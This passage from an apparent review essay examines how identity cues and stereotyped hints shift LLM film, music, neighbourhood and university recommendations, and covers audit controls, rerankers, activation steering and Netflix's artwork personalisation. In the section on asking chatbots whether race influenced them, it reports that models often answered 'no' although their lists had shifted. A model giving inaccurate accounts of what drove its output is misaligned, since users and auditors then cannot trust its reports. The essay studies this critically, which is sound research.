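| Last.fm, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.583 | 0.616 | 0.033 | 0.061 |
| Last.fm, Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.624 | 0.049 | 0.065 |

In the paraphrase column, rewording an instruction without changing its meaning produced a Drift of 0.45 to 0.61, more than in the invented example, where two of the five films were new. Without the controls, auditors would have attributed GPT-5.6 Terra's Drift of 0.64 on Last.fm to gender and age, although rewording alone produced 0.61. This casts doubt on any earlier audit that only compared lists made with and without an identity cue.

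The identity cue added less Drift to music lists than to film lists (0.036 against 0.069 on average), although music lists were less stable overall. Last.fm has a much larger catalogue with many similar tracks, so small changes in wording can easily reshuffle a list.

SliceShift is better evidence of stereotyped taste inference, because random reshuffling should not systematically favour the group in the cue. A value of 0.06 is equivalent to replacing six of the 20 films with ones whose excess popularity is 0.2 higher. But Gan and Dong report SliceShift only for the cue, not for the paraphrases. The paraphrase value would probably be close to zero, but without it there is no control for the effect of wording on the direction of the change.

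The popularity calculation could also create some SliceShift by itself. Suppose 40% of women and 40% of all users liked a film, while 50% of women liked the women's favourite film and 70% of all users liked the overall favourite. The film's popularity is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 among women and 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 among all users, so its excess is 0.23 even though women like it no more than other users do. If a cue made a model choose better-known films in general, SliceShift could then rise without any stereotype.

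The paraphrases reword the instruction while the identity cue adds a sentence, so adding an irrelevant sentence about the account would have been a closer comparison. Running the same prompt twice would have shown how much the lists vary when nothing changes. The published figures average over gender, age and the two combined, so they don't show which cue had the larger effect.

### Similar lists from different internal states

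A model may respond internally to an identity cue even when its list stays the same, so Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, looked inside six open models while they recommended films, books and games. Their benchmark, FAIRGAP, gives the model up to 20 items from a person's history and a summary of their favourite genres. Paired prompts for the same person differ only in one sentence, such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". Other pairs compare someone in their 20s with someone in their 50s, or a Black user with a white user.

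The researchers measured the change in the ten recommendations with rank-biased overlap. To measure the change inside the model, they used its hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. They calculated one minus the cosine similarity between the two prompts' hidden states at four depths. They averaged the four results, giving more weight to depths where a simple classifier could more easily recover the identity from the hidden states.

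| Average change in the list | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Books | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Games | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

These are large changes. With Mistral-7B, the film lists for a Black and a white user with the same history had almost nothing in common (0.98). But FAIRGAP has no paraphrase control. Its average for gender and films is about the same as the Drift that Gan and Dong got from paraphrasing film prompts, although the models and list lengths differ. Wording matters here too, since the change in Llama's film lists ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 when Lu and colleagues described the two ages in four ways.

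Changes in the models' hidden states were only weakly related to changes in the lists. For each combination of identity and subject, the average correlation across the six models was between 0.04 and 0.22. Some users got similar lists even though the model's hidden states differed a lot, which Lu and colleagues describe as a bias that ordinary audits cannot detect.

That conclusion seems too strong. Any model that can understand the sentence will process "woman" and "man" differently, and the difference is harmless if it never affects a recommendation. Users with a stable list and a large internal change will also turn up whenever the two measures are weakly related. When the researchers split both measures at the median, 23% of users fell into this group, compared with the 25% expected if the measures were unrelated. The correlation also depends on which hidden states they use. For gender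 and films with Llama, it was −0.24 using the words of the cue, 0.06 using the end of the prompt and 0.18 using an average over the whole prompt.

The internal measure adds a reason not to rely on a single request. If the hidden states still contain the cue, it could affect the answer to a different question, even if this answer is unchanged.

Lu and colleagues also tried to remove gender from inside the model. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for "woman" and "man" prompts and subtracted that component in the five layers where it was largest. This method, called activation steering, changes the model's internal numbers instead of the profile. It reduced the internal change in all three tests, but the lists for women and men became more different each time.

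| Test (gender) | Internal change, before and after | List change, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Films, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0068 to 0.0009 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Books, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0032 to 0.0019 | 0.38 to 0.59 |
| Films, Qwen3-32B | 0.0011 to 0.0001 | 0.36 to 0.76 |

They suspect that the intervention made recommendations less stable in general. If so, the lists produced by two paraphrases of the same prompt should also differ more after the intervention than before it, but they did not test this.

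### Reordering the finished list

A service can also leave the model alone and correct its output. Gan and Dong do this with a reranker that needs no training. The model suggests 30 titles, and the reranker keeps the first five in place and gives each of the others a score:

score = α × *r* + (1 − α) × (1 − popularity within the group)

The value *r* depends on the model's ranking and falls from 0.92 at the top of the list to 0.2 at position 30. The weight α is usually about 0.7 but varies between 0.5 and 0.9. It is higher when a person's history is more typical of their group, such as a woman who already watches what most women watch. A high α mostly keeps the model's order, while a low α moves films that are popular with the group down the list.

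Suppose the model put *Amélie* (popularity among women 0.65) in position 15 and *Solaris* (0.10) in position 22. A woman whose history is half as mainstream as the average has an α of 0.6. *Solaris* then scores 0.51 and *Amélie* 0.34, so *Solaris* moves ahead and could enter the final 20. For a woman whose history is twice as mainstream as the average, α is 0.9, and *Amélie* stays ahead, 0.34 to 0.31.

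| Averages over both datasets and all models | Drift | SliceShift | Hit rate | MRR | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List with the cue, unchanged | 0.583 | 0.061 | 0.842 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| Penalty for popularity among all users | 0.581 | 0.065 | 0.742 | 0.473 | 0.474 |
| Penalty for popularity in the group, same α for everyone | 0.554 | 0.048 | 0.841 | 0.481 | 0.480 |
| Full reranker | 0.542 | 0.023 | 0.885 | 0.503 | 0.487 |

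The full reranker cut SliceShift by 62% and brought Drift close to 0.530, the average for paraphrases. The hit rate, the share of people with at least one correct item in the top 20, rose by four points. NDCG fell by only 0.009 on average, but for GPT-5.6 Terra on Last.fm it fell from 0.550 to 0.497. Gan and Dong also report a gain on their own measure, Difficulty@20. Some of that gain is built in, because the reranker promotes items that are unpopular within the group and the measure gives extra credit when those items are correct.

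The reranker penalises a film for its popularity within the group, rather than for how much more popular it is there than elsewhere, so a film that everyone likes also loses points. The service also has to know a person's gender to remove the effect of gender from their list.

### Correcting the list as the model builds it

A reranker can only rearrange titles that the model has already suggested. Wu and He (2026), in *FAIDER*, a paper from November 2026, correct each choice while the list is still growing. At every position, the system considers several candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

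log *P*(candidate) − λ × disparity

where *P* is the probability that the model gives the candidate. To calculate the disparity, the system converts the list so far, including the candidate, into an embedding. It compares this with reference items from users who have very similar histories but a different gender, and uses the largest distance it finds. A candidate that moves a woman's list far from what similar men like therefore loses points.

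If a finished list exceeds a fixed disparity limit, the weight λ rises by 0.0475 for the next user; otherwise it falls by 0.0025. Nineteen acceptable lists therefore cancel out one violation, which keeps the violation rate near the 5% target. Wu and He call this the soft version and compare it with a hard version that rejects every candidate over the limit and gives no list if none remain.

They tested both on films from MovieLens and Amazon, changing the user's gender but not the history. Their measure is the average distance between the embeddings of the two lists. Unlike Drift, it reflects how similar the films are, so replacing *Thief* with *Collateral* adds little to the distance, while replacing it with *Notting Hill* adds much more.

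| Dataset and model | Distance: no correction | Distance: hard | Distance: soft | NDCG: no correction | NDCG: hard | NDCG: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, Qwen3-8B | 0.742 | 0.389 | 0.474 | 0.458 | 0.432 | 0.446 |
| MovieLens, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 0.398 | 0.243 | 0.402 | 0.371 | 0.397 |
| Amazon, Qwen3-8B | 0.814 | 0.574 | 0.491 | 0.351 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Amazon, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.768 | 0.509 | 0.411 | 0.312 | 0.283 | 0.306 |

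The soft version reduced the distance by 36% to 65% and lowered NDCG by at most 0.012. It produced a smaller distance than the hard version in three of the four tests, even though the hard version enforces its limit strictly. Wu and He explain that the limit compares a user with other people, while the test compares two lists for the same user, so meeting the limit does not directly improve the test result.

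In these experiments, the researchers supplied the candidates and the system chose among them, although the method is described as having the model propose them. Many services also work from a supplied list, but the experiments don't show what would happen if the model had to suggest films itself and nearly all its suggestions were stereotyped. The guarantee about the violation rate also depends on there being acceptable candidates to choose from.

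### Why not delete the sentence?

If a sentence about gender distorts the recommendations, the obvious remedy is to remove it. That would leave the history-only list, whose Drift and SliceShift are zero by definition, and the service would not need a reranker or a record of anyone's gender. Gan and Dong do not include this option among the methods they compare. They also don't report how well the history-only list predicted what people went on to watch or play, so it is unclear from their results whether adding the sentence ever improved accuracy.

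Adding an identity could have made the recommendations more accurate, since the cues were true and the groups differ somewhat in what they like. But 25 liked films are much better evidence of a person's taste than their gender is, as the base rates in the previous section suggest, so any gain would probably be small. There is weak, indirect evidence that the cue reduced accuracy instead. In Gan and Dong's test, pushing down films that were popular with the group raised the hit rate, while pushing down films that were popular with everyone lowered it a lot. This may be because the cue had brought in some films that suited the group better than the person, though NDCG fell slightly. Wu and He found that the soft correction raised recall on Amazon by 0.001, and they suggest that the uncorrected model had picked stereotypical items the user didn't like. A difference that small could easily be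 chance, and recall fell on MovieLens.

FAIRGAP doesn't answer the question either, because Lu and colleagues compare lists made with the cue "woman" to lists made with "man", and never to lists made with no cue. The two lists often differed in how well they matched the genres in the person's history. For gender and films, the typical difference was between 0.03 and 0.24, depending on the model, on a measure that averaged only 0.38. So one of the two cues often produced a clearly worse match for the same person, but the figures don't show whether it was the false one.

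Until someone shows a benefit, a service that already has a person's history has little reason to put their gender or age in the prompt. But Deldjoo and Di Noia argue that deleting such terms does not solve the whole problem, partly because some people mention their identity on purpose so that suggestions will reflect it. A Muslim viewer who asks for films about families like theirs is stating a preference, and a service that removed the word "Muslim" would be ignoring the request. It would do better to store the preference ("films about Muslim families") and leave out the viewer's identity.

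Their other reason is that people's interactions and preferences can reflect such attributes even if no sentence states them. This is harder to deal with in a written taste profile than in a separate gender field, because the cue may be part of a useful sentence. A service can reduce "a young mother who unwinds with heist films" to the heist films, but it is much less clear what to remove from a profile that only mentions school runs and lullabies.

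## Chatbots that infer who a user is from what the user mentions

A language model may treat a profile that mentions school runs and lullabies as a description of a mother, even if the profile doesn't state a gender. Chatbots can make similar guesses in any conversation, because people who ask for advice tend to mention a sport, a job or a favourite dish. In experiments, such details have moved recommendations in the same direction as a stated identity, though usually by less. The effect is clearest when researchers choose details for being stereotypical, and much weaker in the real conversations they have studied.

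### 120,000 invented requests

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) asked seven chatbots for five universities or five neighbourhoods on behalf of invented Americans. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. Each model answered 8,600 requests per task, or about 120,000 across all models and both tasks.

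Someone looking for a neighbourhood gave a city (New York, Los Angeles or Chicago), a monthly budget and a means of transport, and sometimes a job or a hobby. Someone choosing a university gave grades, a test score and preferences such as cost. The researchers then added race in one of three ways, or left it out:

| Cue | What the request contained |
|---|---|
| None | Standard American English and generic interests, such as playing sports |
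| Dialect | Wording typical of a group's English |
| Interests | A sport, club, job or hobby that people stereotypically link to a group |
| Stated | A closing sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" |

To choose the interests, the researchers asked each model for ten things "most uniquely and stereotypically associated with" a group, then removed anything that named the race or appeared for more than one group. Because each model received stereotypes that models had supplied, an effect is easier to find than it would be with most people's hobbies, which would be weaker hints.

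### Interests alone changed the lists

The US government publishes the racial make-up of universities and neighbourhoods, so the researchers could score a list by its mean share. This is the average percentage of people of the user's race in the recommended places:

mean share = (1 / *n*) × Σ (people of the user's race in the place / all people in the place)

Suppose a chatbot recommends five neighbourhoods to a Black user, where Black residents make up 10%, 15%, 5%, 60% and 35% of the population. The mean share is 125/5 = 25%. Five neighbourhoods with 25% each would have the same mean, so the mean doesn't show how much the neighbourhoods differ.

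These are GPT-4o's results for neighbourhoods:

| User's race | No cue | Dialect | Interests | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.5% | 12.5% | 19.7% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 35.2% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 47.1% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| White | 39.2% | 38.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

Mentioning a few stereotyped interests produced about a third of the change that stating "I am Black" did, while dialect had little effect. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, interests raised the Black share from 11.3% to 30.8%, well over half of the effect of stating race. University recommendations changed less. GPT-4o Mini's lists for Black students were about 11% Black with or without the interests, while GPT-4o's rose from 9.4% to 14.0%.

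The explanations that came with the lists also differed. In neighbourhood requests that varied only in dialect, words such as "chef-friendly" were distinctive of answers to Hispanic users and "foodie-friendly" of answers to Asian users. Kantharuban and colleagues interpret this as a stereotype about who cooks and who eats out. But they ranked the most distinctive words without testing whether chance could explain them, and some have a harmless origin. For example, "agricultural" and "greensboro" were both distinctive of university lists for users who said they were Black, and Greensboro has a historically Black university with "Agricultural" in its name.

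### Lists that leave out most of the city

The same five neighbourhoods could be a good answer for one person and a poor one if every member of a group receives them. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy, which describes how evenly a set of recommendations is spread over all the available options:

normalised entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *d*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of recommendations that went to option *i*, and *d* is the number of options. The result is 0 if a model always names the same place and 1 if it names all places equally often. In an invented city with eight neighbourhoods:

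| How a model spreads its recommendations | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| All to one neighbourhood | 0 |
| Half each to two neighbourhoods | log 2 / log 8 = 0.33 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to four neighbourhoods | 1.75 / 3 = 0.58 |
| 1/8 to each of the eight | 1 |

When users stated that they were Black, six of the seven models scored between 0.30 and 0.53, while the real distribution of Black residents across the three cities scores 0.77. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.11, and the neighbourhoods it recommended housed 7.8% of the cities' Black residents, while Gemini's housed more than half. The 0.11 is suspiciously low, because if every answer named five different neighbourhoods, the score could not fall below log 5 / log *d*, where *d* is the number of neighbourhoods to choose from. Even with 1,000 neighbourhoods, that minimum is 0.23. The model may often have named fewer than five, or the researchers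 may have merged several when matching names to official neighbourhoods.

The comparison with reality is also strict, since a random sample of the city wouldn't suit someone with a small budget and no car. The researchers report entropy only for requests that stated a race, so the figures don't show that stating it made the lists narrower. White users' lists were nearly as concentrated, with entropy of 0.46 to 0.62 for the same six models against 0.87 in reality. The models seem to have recommended mostly a few neighbourhoods to every group, with the selection varying by group.

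### "Did my race influence your recommendations?"

After each list, the researchers asked the model this question and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The models usually answered yes when a Black, Hispanic or Asian user had stated their race, but at most 7.7% of the time when the request contained only interests or dialect.

The lists had often changed even when the chatbot answered "no". In the neighbourhood task, the average list after a "no" contained a higher share of the user's race than a list without any cue, by 0.4 to 8.2 percentage points, for all seven models and all three groups. With GPT-4o and Black users, the share was 12.5% without a cue, 15.9% after a "no" and 35.6% after a "yes". These averages probably understate the effect of interests, because they include the dialect requests, whose lists changed little. The evidence for universities is more mixed. For Black students,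 the share in GPT-4o Mini's lists was 11.18% after a "no" and 11.17% without a cue, so in that case the answer was accurate.

The other answers were not necessarily lies. A model writes its reply to the second question as new text and has no record of what led to the first. A model that associates basketball directly with certain neighbourhoods may never have represented the user as Black. Its "no" is then true in a narrow sense, although the user still receives a stereotyped list. Whether or not they were lies, the "no" answers ruled out very little, while a "yes" was a good sign that race had mattered.

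### No identity cue, and still not neutral

Lists generated without any cue from interests or stated race were closest to those of White users, so removing these cues does not make a list neutral. Adding "I am White" left the White share of the neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended at 39.2%, whereas adding "I am Black" raised the Black share by almost 22 percentage points. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that White users get similar results whether or not they mention race, while other users must reveal more to get a personalised list.

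This argument has two gaps. A list of neighbourhoods can't have a high share of every group at once, so any default list will be closer to some groups than to others. And nobody asked real users what they wanted. The conclusion depends on the assumption that a neighbourhood with more Black residents serves a Black user better, which is true of some people and offensive to others. White users were also somewhat affected. Interests associated with White people raised the White share of Llama 3.1 405B's neighbourhoods from 51.5% to 62.5%, although stating "I am White" lowered it slightly.

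Still, the finding rules out the simplest remedy, which is to tell the model nothing about the user. Without that information, the model falls back on the assumptions in its training data, which are not neutral. Training a model to disregard identity can also have uneven effects. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), from the University of Birmingham, tested this with a guessing game in which probability theory gives the exact weight that a person's report deserves. Models declined to assess the report of a person described as Black up to 46% of the time, against 9% for a person described as white. When they did assess the reports, they trusted the Black person slightly more.

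Two Black students may write nearly the same request for college recommendations, though one wants to attend a historically Black university and the other only wants good engineering courses. A service that ignores identity serves the first student poorly, but using identity to choose recommendations steers the second student by race. Such steering is especially serious in housing, because American lenders and officials long kept minority residents out of certain areas.

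### Using identity only on request

Kantharuban and colleagues propose that a model should use identity only when the user wants it to, start from neutral assumptions otherwise, and always disclose when identity played a part. This rule has the advantage of letting the person affected decide. In interviews for *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), users of AI companions presented as having a race preferred to be asked about their preferences, and one worried that a system might infer their race to target its answers. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), a survey of 100 people, about 10% wanted answers adapted to their accent. One respondent recalled that ChatGPT addressed them as a Black male when they asked about acne, although they had never told it their race.

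Each part of the rule is harder to apply than it sounds. The researchers reasonably counted "Keep in mind that I am Black" as a request to use race. But a user who tells an assistant that she is 67 to check a pension rule has not asked it to recommend films suited to 67-year-olds months later. An assistant that stores her age without her reason for giving it cannot distinguish that disclosure from a request to use her age. The rule's neutral assumptions don't exist, as the study's own default lists show.

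Models also tend to stereotype when they do use identity. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) applied the "only on request" rule to eight models that process speech. One test measured personalisation by asking the models to adapt to the speaker, for example by choosing between a men's and a women's razor. A second measured stereotyping by having them choose between continuations that had nothing to do with such a request. When the speaker's gender was stated in text, the models nearly always made the correct personalised choice. But stating the speaker's age or gender also raised the rate of stereotypical choices in the second test, by 20.1 percentage points for elderly speakers, 9.2 for young ones, 4.7 for women and 3.4 for men. For gender, the models that stereotyped least also tended to personalise least, so much of their apparent fairness may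 have been a failure to use the information at all.

A service can't rely on asking the model in order to disclose these inferences, because a "no" was weak evidence that the model had made none. It could instead run the request again without the cue and tell the user what changed. It would need to control for wording, because PromptShift found that paraphrasing alone can change half of a film list.

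A service can avoid much of the difficulty of inferring taste by asking users directly, for example whether they would like more films with Black leads, and storing only the answer.

### What happens inside the model

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, examined how a model's internal picture of a user changes during a conversation. They wrote 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each conversation, the user introduced themselves, with or without stating a demographic group, then asked six questions that mentioned food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some items were neutral, such as bread, and others were stereotypical, such as miso soup for Asian users.

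To detect what a model had inferred, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict an attribute from a model's hidden states. They trained the probes on the introductions, where the right answer was known, then applied them later in the conversation.

When users mentioned stereotypically Asian items without stating their race, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. But when the user asked directly, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect questions revealed more. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, Llama was asked for a story about a festival from the user's own culture and wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

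Stereotypes could even override what users had said about themselves. In the researchers' example, a model comes to represent a man as a woman after he talks about designing clothes. The probes assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of Llama's conversations where a stereotype conflicted with the user's stated gender. Only Gemma's answers consistently shifted toward the stereotyped gender, with mentions of it rising by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

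After neutral conversations, the probes tended to classify users of Llama and Gemma as children, though nothing in those conversations suggested it. A probe may also react to words about Asian food without the model having formed any view of the user. The changed answers are therefore better evidence than the 98.8% that the model forms such a view.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes to correct the models. They multiplied the probe's weights for the user's stated group by a constant and added the result to the hidden states at some layers. This worked well when users had stated an identity. The stated group became the most probable completion of a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When the constant was too large, the model answered with only the name of the group. But when users had not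 stated an identity, pushing the model towards "no information" failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This case matters more for recommenders, because few people state their race or gender before asking for a film.

### Hints about identity and lists of five films

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) later tested film recommendations. The researchers wrote conversations in which the user gave one hint per turn, such as a dish, a hobby or a cultural reference, and then asked for five films. They paired each one with a conversation that used neutral details on the same topics. They ran 50 pairs for each of nine groups on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

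The researchers compared the plots of the two lists and counted how many films GPT-4o associated with the group. Hints that a user was Black or a child changed the lists of all five models, while hints that a user was White changed none. The result for White users fits the neighbourhood results, where the default was already closest to White users. It may also be partly due to the labels, because the researchers defined "white" films narrowly, as Westerns, country music biopics, small-town stories and European costume dramas.

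Not all of these changes are stereotyped taste inference. Suggesting animated films to someone who talks about playground games is probably sensible. Someone who mentions celebrating Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the subject is similar, whether or not the model has inferred anything about race. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

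They also tried to remove the effect with activation steering, as Lu and colleagues had done for gender, but based it on the difference between hinted and neutral conversations. With Qwen3-8B, this lowered the share of films associated with race by up to 0.128, or about 0.6 films in a list of five. Removing a random component of the same size, a control Lu and colleagues did not have, changed the share by only 0.001. Telling the model to ignore demographics had a much weaker effect, and with Mistral-7B it sometimes moved the list the wrong way.

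The largest reductions came from subtracting five times the component the researchers measured, so part of the effect may be overcorrection. The films moved away from the hinted list, but the study did not show that they returned to what the user would have received with neutral details. Removing one attribute without disturbing another worked in only three of 18 tests. A service could hardly rely on this method yet, and could not use it at all with a commercial model whose hidden states it cannot access.

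### Real conversations contain weaker hints

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 real English conversations from people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of these conversations and compared three models' answers across demographic groups.

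The differences between groups were tiny. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the most distant groups averaged about $360, while two individual conversations could move the recommendation by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answer much better than the person's identity did, so a user who had been discussing a job search might receive a different figure from one who had been planning a trip. The model Kimi K2.6 was also poor at guessing a writer's demographics from a conversation. It beat always guessing the largest group only for gender and proficiency in English, and not for age, ethnicity, religion, education or marital status.

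Longer chat histories reveal more about a user. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers removed all explicit self-descriptions from users' chat histories and asked Llama 3.3 70B to guess their attributes. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country. Always guessing the largest group would score 0.52 and 0.26. Some of the model's reasoning was stereotyped, such as treating an interest in technology as a sign that the user was a man. That reasoning would misclassify a woman who writes about graphics cards, however high the average score. Listening histories can also reveal nationality, according to a study described in *From Beats to Breaches*.

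This matters for written taste profiles, which condense months of behaviour into a few lines. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that demographic profiles made five of seven models' answers fit people better on average, but only by making the answers for different individuals more alike, and that real conversation history partly offset this. It advises against reducing an assistant's long-term memory to a demographic summary. For the fan of Michael Mann, "watched *Heat* twice and stopped *Notting Hill* after ten minutes" is a safer note than "young man who likes action".

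### Products, restaurants and investments

Research from 2026 on other kinds of recommendation gives mixed results. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for each of 15 combinations of race and gender, and repeated each request 15 times. Words such as "hair", "oil" and "lotion" distinguished the lists for Black people, "facial", "tea" and "rice" those for Asian people, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" those for White people. A classifier could tell another group's text from the text for White people about 98% of the time, even after the researchers deleted words naming race or gender.

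The prompt, however, named only a group and asked why its members would need each product, which practically requires a generalisation. The experiment is most useful for showing what a model offers when someone asks it to consider race and gives it no other information. A Black customer who wants their identity considered may not be looking for hair oil.

Dialect clearly affected restaurant recommendations, though it hardly affected neighbourhood recommendations. Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, gave models the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20. None of the questions was meant to express a preference for a cuisine. Compared with questions in Southern American English, Llama 3.1 70B picked an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the question mixed Hindi and English,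 and 3.8 more when it was in Indian English. The larger of OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models showed no significant difference, so a recommender need not react this way.

Investment advice seems to be different. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), adding a statement of race to people's own questions barely changed the recommended portfolio, but adding a statement of gender did change it. The paper suggests that developers may train models more strictly against differences by race. If so, a service that tests only for differences by race could miss differences by gender.

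A chatbot's answers also depend on the kind of cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, in which names, dialect, past conversations or a plain statement conveyed the user's race and gender. The same kind of cue changed answers in nearly the same way for Black and White users (a correlation of 0.98), while different kinds of cue for the same race changed them much less similarly (0.66). In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues favoured Black users and others White users. A film service that tests only first names therefore learns little about how its model treats hobbies or dialect.

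### From neighbourhoods to films and songs

The basic mechanism extends to films, since Yan and colleagues changed film lists without stating anyone's identity. Normalised entropy is also easy to apply to films. A service could calculate it over the directors or genres it recommends to each group, as long as it compares the result with what members of that group choose to watch.

Mean share transfers less well, because no census records who watches a film such as *Thief*. The closest substitute is PromptShift's comparison of a film's popularity within a group and among everyone, which requires viewing records with reliable demographic data. GPT-4o's labels are easier to obtain but less reliable. When a human annotator labelled a sample of the same films using Yan and colleagues' definitions, the annotator and GPT-4o agreed on 93% of the labels for race but only 63% for age.

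The largest difference is that an interest can be good evidence of taste. Playing basketball is almost no evidence of where someone should live, but it is a fair reason to suggest *Hoop Dreams*. It is a poor reason to suggest *Boyz n the Hood*, unless the user's other choices support that suggestion. To test whether a model is responding to the interest or to a stereotype, researchers could give it a person's viewing history, add a hobby that is stereotypical of a group, and check whether the list moves towards films about the hobby or films that the group likes. None of these experiments did this. PromptShift used viewing histories but stated the identity outright, and Yan and colleagues used hints without a history.

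A bad film suggestion does much less harm than a bad choice of university, and the viewer can usually see that it is wrong. The risk grows when the system saves its guess about the user in a profile, because every later recommendation will start from that guess. If the user reads the profile, as with the reading app Fable's summaries, the guess can also be insulting.

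## Netflix's film posters and Fable's reading summaries

In October 2018, Black Netflix subscribers complained that the service was advertising films to them with pictures of minor Black characters. In December 2024, a woman who had just read three books by Black authors received a summary from the reading app Fable that suggested she read a white author now and then. Netflix's system chose among existing pictures without giving a reason, while Fable's wrote a sentence that explicitly mentioned race.

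### How Netflix chooses a picture

Two people browsing Netflix can see different pictures for the same film. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (Chandrashekar, Amat and colleagues, December 2017) explains the company's method. Netflix had previously looked for the one picture of each title that drew the most plays across all members. The new system chooses a picture for each viewer from up to a few dozen. In the engineers' examples, someone who has watched many romances sees *Good Will Hunting* with a picture of Matt Damon and Minnie Driver, while someone who prefers comedies sees Robin Williams. The picture for *Pulp Fiction* shows Uma Thurman or John Travolta, depending on whose films the person has watched.

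Netflix's system learns these rules from plays. This is difficult because Netflix can show a viewer only one picture of a film at a time. If the viewer plays the film, the picture may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted to watch it anyway. To distinguish these cases, Netflix shows some pictures at random. In the simplest version, which its engineers presented at QCon (2018), a software conference, the system shows a random picture some of the time and a personalised one the rest of the time. It records the viewer, the title, the picture and whether the viewer played the title. From these records, a model estimates how likely a viewer is to play a title after seeing each picture, and Netflix shows the picture with the highest estimate. This method is called a contextual bandit.

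The possible inputs that Chandrashekar and colleagues list include the titles and genres someone has played, their country, preferred languages and device, and the time of day, but not race. The engineers also consider the quality of each play, so that the model does not learn to favour "clickbait" pictures that make people start a film they don't really get into. In a live test, personalised pictures clearly beat the single best picture, and they helped most with titles the viewer had not interacted with before.

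### The complaints of October 2018

On 18 October 2018, the writer and podcaster Stacia L. Brown posted the picture Netflix had shown her for *Like Father*, which stars two white actors, Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer. The picture showed two Black supporting actors, Leonard Ouzts and Blaire Brooks, who by Brown's estimate had perhaps ten minutes on screen and 20 lines between them. Brown asked other Black subscribers whether Netflix was also using Black cast members to get them to watch, and many thought it was. Quartz's *Why are black Netflix viewers seeing ads showing minor black characters* describes similar pictures for *Sierra Burgess Is a Loser* and *The Good Cop*, and reports that a white user saw mostly white cast members for the same two titles.

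Netflix denied reports that it looked at demographics. It said that it did not ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity, so it could not use them, and that "the only information we use is a member's viewing history". Axios' *The pitfalls of online personalization* (2018) adds that Cindy Holland, the executive in charge of original series, had argued in July of that year that demographics were a poor guide to what people like to watch.

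This reply does not settle Brown's question, because a system can show Black viewers posters featuring Black actors without any record of who is Black.

### How viewing history could stand in for race

Imagine a film with two white leads and two Black supporting actors. Netflix shows 1,000 viewers one of two pictures at random:

| Viewer's history | Shown the leads | Plays | Shown the supporting actors | Plays |
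|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many titles with Black leads | 100 | 4 | 100 | 6 |
| Few or none | 400 | 20 | 400 | 8 |

Netflix uses such records to test a new way of choosing pictures before launching it, using a technique called replay. Replay keeps only the viewers who happened to get the picture the new method would have chosen for them, then calculates what share of them played the film. A method that shows everyone the lead actors scores (4 + 20)/500 = 4.8%. One that shows the supporting actors to the first group and the lead actors to the second scores (6 + 20)/500 = 5.2%, so it does better. A real trial would need far more viewers to confirm such a small difference.

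Suppose that a fifth of the audience is Black, and that 60% of Black viewers and 10% of the others have the first kind of history. The winning method shows the picture of the supporting actors to 60% of Black viewers and 10% of everyone else, although the data contain nothing about race. Two in five of the people who see that picture are not Black.

Part of this is ordinary personalisation. Someone who has chosen many films with Black leads has given the system evidence about their taste, and may be glad to know that a film has Black actors in it. But the picture misrepresents this film, because the two actors shown are not its leads. Netflix's check on the quality of plays could easily miss the problem, because a viewer who watches to the end waiting for those two actors to return looks the same as a satisfied one.

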